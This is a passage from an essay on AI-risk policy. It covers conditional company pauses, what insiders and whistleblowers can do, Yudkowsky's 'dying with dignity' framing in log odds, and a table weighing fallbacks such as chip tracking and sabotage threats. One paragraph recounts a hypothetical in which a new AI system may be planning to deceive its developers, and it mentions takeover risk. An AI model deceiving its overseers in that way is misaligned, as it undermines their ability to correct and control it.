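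The heads of several AI companies have said they would slow down if the others did, but they can all keep that promise without anyone stopping. Suppose five companies would stop once 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of their competitors, respectively, had stopped. None of them will stop first. But if the first company stops anyway, the second follows, then the third, and soon all five have stopped. By stopping, one company could therefore gain far more time than its own lead, provided the others meant what they said.

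Companies could strengthen their promises by naming a date, the competitors who must join, and an inspector who can confirm that everyone has stopped. They might need an exemption from competition law, which generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. They would also need a rule for newcomers, because otherwise a new company could hire the idle researchers and continue their work.

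### What individuals can do

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argues that even if a careless company had only about ten employees trying to prevent misalignment, they could substantially reduce the danger on a minimal budget. Far more worried people would be outside the company than inside it, so outsiders should prepare research the ten could use straight away.

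Such a team might find a problem but be unable to do anything about it. In 2022 Yudkowsky imagined researchers warning their managers that a new system might be planning to deceive them. The managers ask what to do, and nobody knows of a remedy. The company carries on because the evidence is uncertain and competitors are close behind. Insiders are much more useful if they have the authority to stop a project, or someone outside the company to tell.

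People who work on making AI more capable could refuse to do that work or resign. One resignation would slow a leading company very little, because it has many other technical staff and may soon find a replacement. If hundreds of employees resigned together, they would slow the company more and be harder for the public to ignore. Unless the company is using its safety team mainly to look responsible, a safety researcher has more reason to stay than they do, because one departure from a team of ten removes a tenth of it.

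Whistleblowers can tell governments what a company has built before it announces anything. Kokotajlo lists better protection for them among the modest laws he would pass now, and California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Whistleblowers would have more effect if companies were legally required to disclose dangerous capabilities. Building superintelligence is legal, so an employee who reports such a project may not be revealing anything illegal.

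Campaigning may still be worthwhile when every strong bill fails, because public opinion on AI has been hard to predict. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that almost everyone he knew had expected the public to worry about jobs and ignore superintelligence. Many Americans now take the danger of an AI takeover seriously, and some of the loudest complaints have been about data centres' water use. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Kokotajlo's view that people should recommend what would actually be good even if their audience probably won't listen.

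Alignment research is worth continuing because the pessimists may be wrong about how hard alignment is. Benson-Tilsen thinks too many people have drawn that conclusion. In his *FAQ*, he asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on regulation, or the third trying to speed up human enhancement. A newcomer can often contribute more in a neglected field. But without a halt, enhancement may come too late to help, so his argument is stronger for people who think AGI is far away or that a halt is fairly likely.

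Other people could strengthen society's defences. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft, and having AI companies detect and prevent malicious use of their systems. Kokotajlo expects well-funded defenders with better AI to handle most criminals and terrorists, but he is less sure about engineered diseases, which may be much easier to release than to stop. These defences probably wouldn't hold against a superintelligence, but they could still help people survive the mistakes of weaker systems and learn from them.

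### Improving the odds when success is unlikely

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky advised people who shared his pessimism to stop expecting humanity to survive and to help it "die with dignity". The date gave readers an excuse to treat this as a joke, but he meant nearly all of it. By dignity he meant humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the log odds are

log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

Doubling the odds of survival always adds 1 to this number, so going from a 1% chance of survival to 2% earns about as much dignity as going from 50% to 67%. Yudkowsky wanted people to feel that a small improvement was worth making, without having to believe it would be enough.

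Log odds rise whenever probability does, so measuring dignity in log odds doesn't change which project gives humanity the best overall chance of survival. But it can mislead people who calculate the gain in each scenario separately and then take the average. Suppose someone thinks the chance of survival is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. A project that would double the 1% adds an average of half a unit of log odds, but only half a percentage point to the chance of survival. A project that would raise the 50% to 60% adds an average of 0.3 units and five percentage points. The second project adds ten times as much to the chance of survival, although it counts for less dignity when the log odds are averaged.

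Much of Yudkowsky's advice was about mistakes that desperate people should avoid. One is to reason that a plan must work because otherwise everyone is dead anyway. People who reason like this tend to do it repeatedly. Someone who assumes away three obstacles, each with a 20% chance of turning out not to exist, is planning for a world with a 0.8% chance of being real. He expected that if people survived, they would have kept facing the facts and so been ready when something unexpectedly went well.

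He also warned against lying or committing crimes to save the world. He argued that such schemes nearly always fail and that the people who plan them overlook the wider consequences. If campaigners lied to raise money or keep the public calm, nobody would have a reason to believe them when cooperation became possible. The same reasoning applies to violence. Attacking an AI researcher or a data centre would leave the other companies free to continue, and would give governments a reason to treat everyone who wants a halt as a threat.

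Some readers who accepted Yudkowsky's goal disliked how he put it. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, found talk of dying depressing and thought it would make him less effective. In card games, an out is a card that could still win the game for a player who is behind, and playing to your outs means choosing moves that will work if that card appears. This comes close to the wishful planning Yudkowsky warned about, but a good player remembers that the card probably won't come and doesn't stake everything on it.

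Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that hardly anyone in power would listen, but he also told people to be ready for lucky surprises. One came a year later, when warnings of extinction received attention that led MIRI to turn to policy work.

### Keeping a later halt possible

A fallback that gains a few months can still be a mistake if it makes a later halt harder. To halt AI development, governments will need to know where the chips are, trust each other's inspectors, and act before dangerous AI can run on hardware that anyone can hide.

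| Fallback | How it could help a later halt | How it could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| One country halts or slows down | Gives its officials practice and shows that it is sincere | The lead may pass to a country that doesn't want to stop |
| Treaty that waits for enough members | The text and the inspectors are ready | Governments may use the wait as an excuse to do nothing |
| Ban on AI that improves AI | Keeps human researchers in the work, whom inspectors can question | Companies may hide their automation |
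| Chip tracking and emergency laws | Shorten the time a halt needs | A government could abuse its new powers |
| Threats of sabotage | May push rivals to accept inspections | Rivals may bury or scatter their data centres |
| Plan C | May produce convincing evidence of danger | Leaves stronger AI for others to steal or copy |
| Stronger defences | More people survive a warning disaster | Leaders may think they are safe enough to continue |

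Threats of sabotage have the most uncertain effect. Hendrycks and colleagues could be right that a government would rather admit inspectors than lose a data centre. But it might instead spread its chips over many secret sites, which would remain after the two sides had made peace.

Plan C may leave too little time to arrange a halt because the best evidence that one is needed arrives late. If a company discovers during a six-month pause that nobody can align its AI, governments have only the rest of those six months to negotiate. By then, the AI may need so few chips that a thief could run it anywhere. Plan A could also end in a shutdown, but it would give leaders years to respond.

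Chip tracking is arguably the best first step. It is useful for a halt, Plan A, enforcing export controls and keeping AI away from terrorists, so governments can start before they choose among these policies. It also gets harder the longer they wait, because inspectors can record new chips at the factory but may have to search a whole country for old ones.
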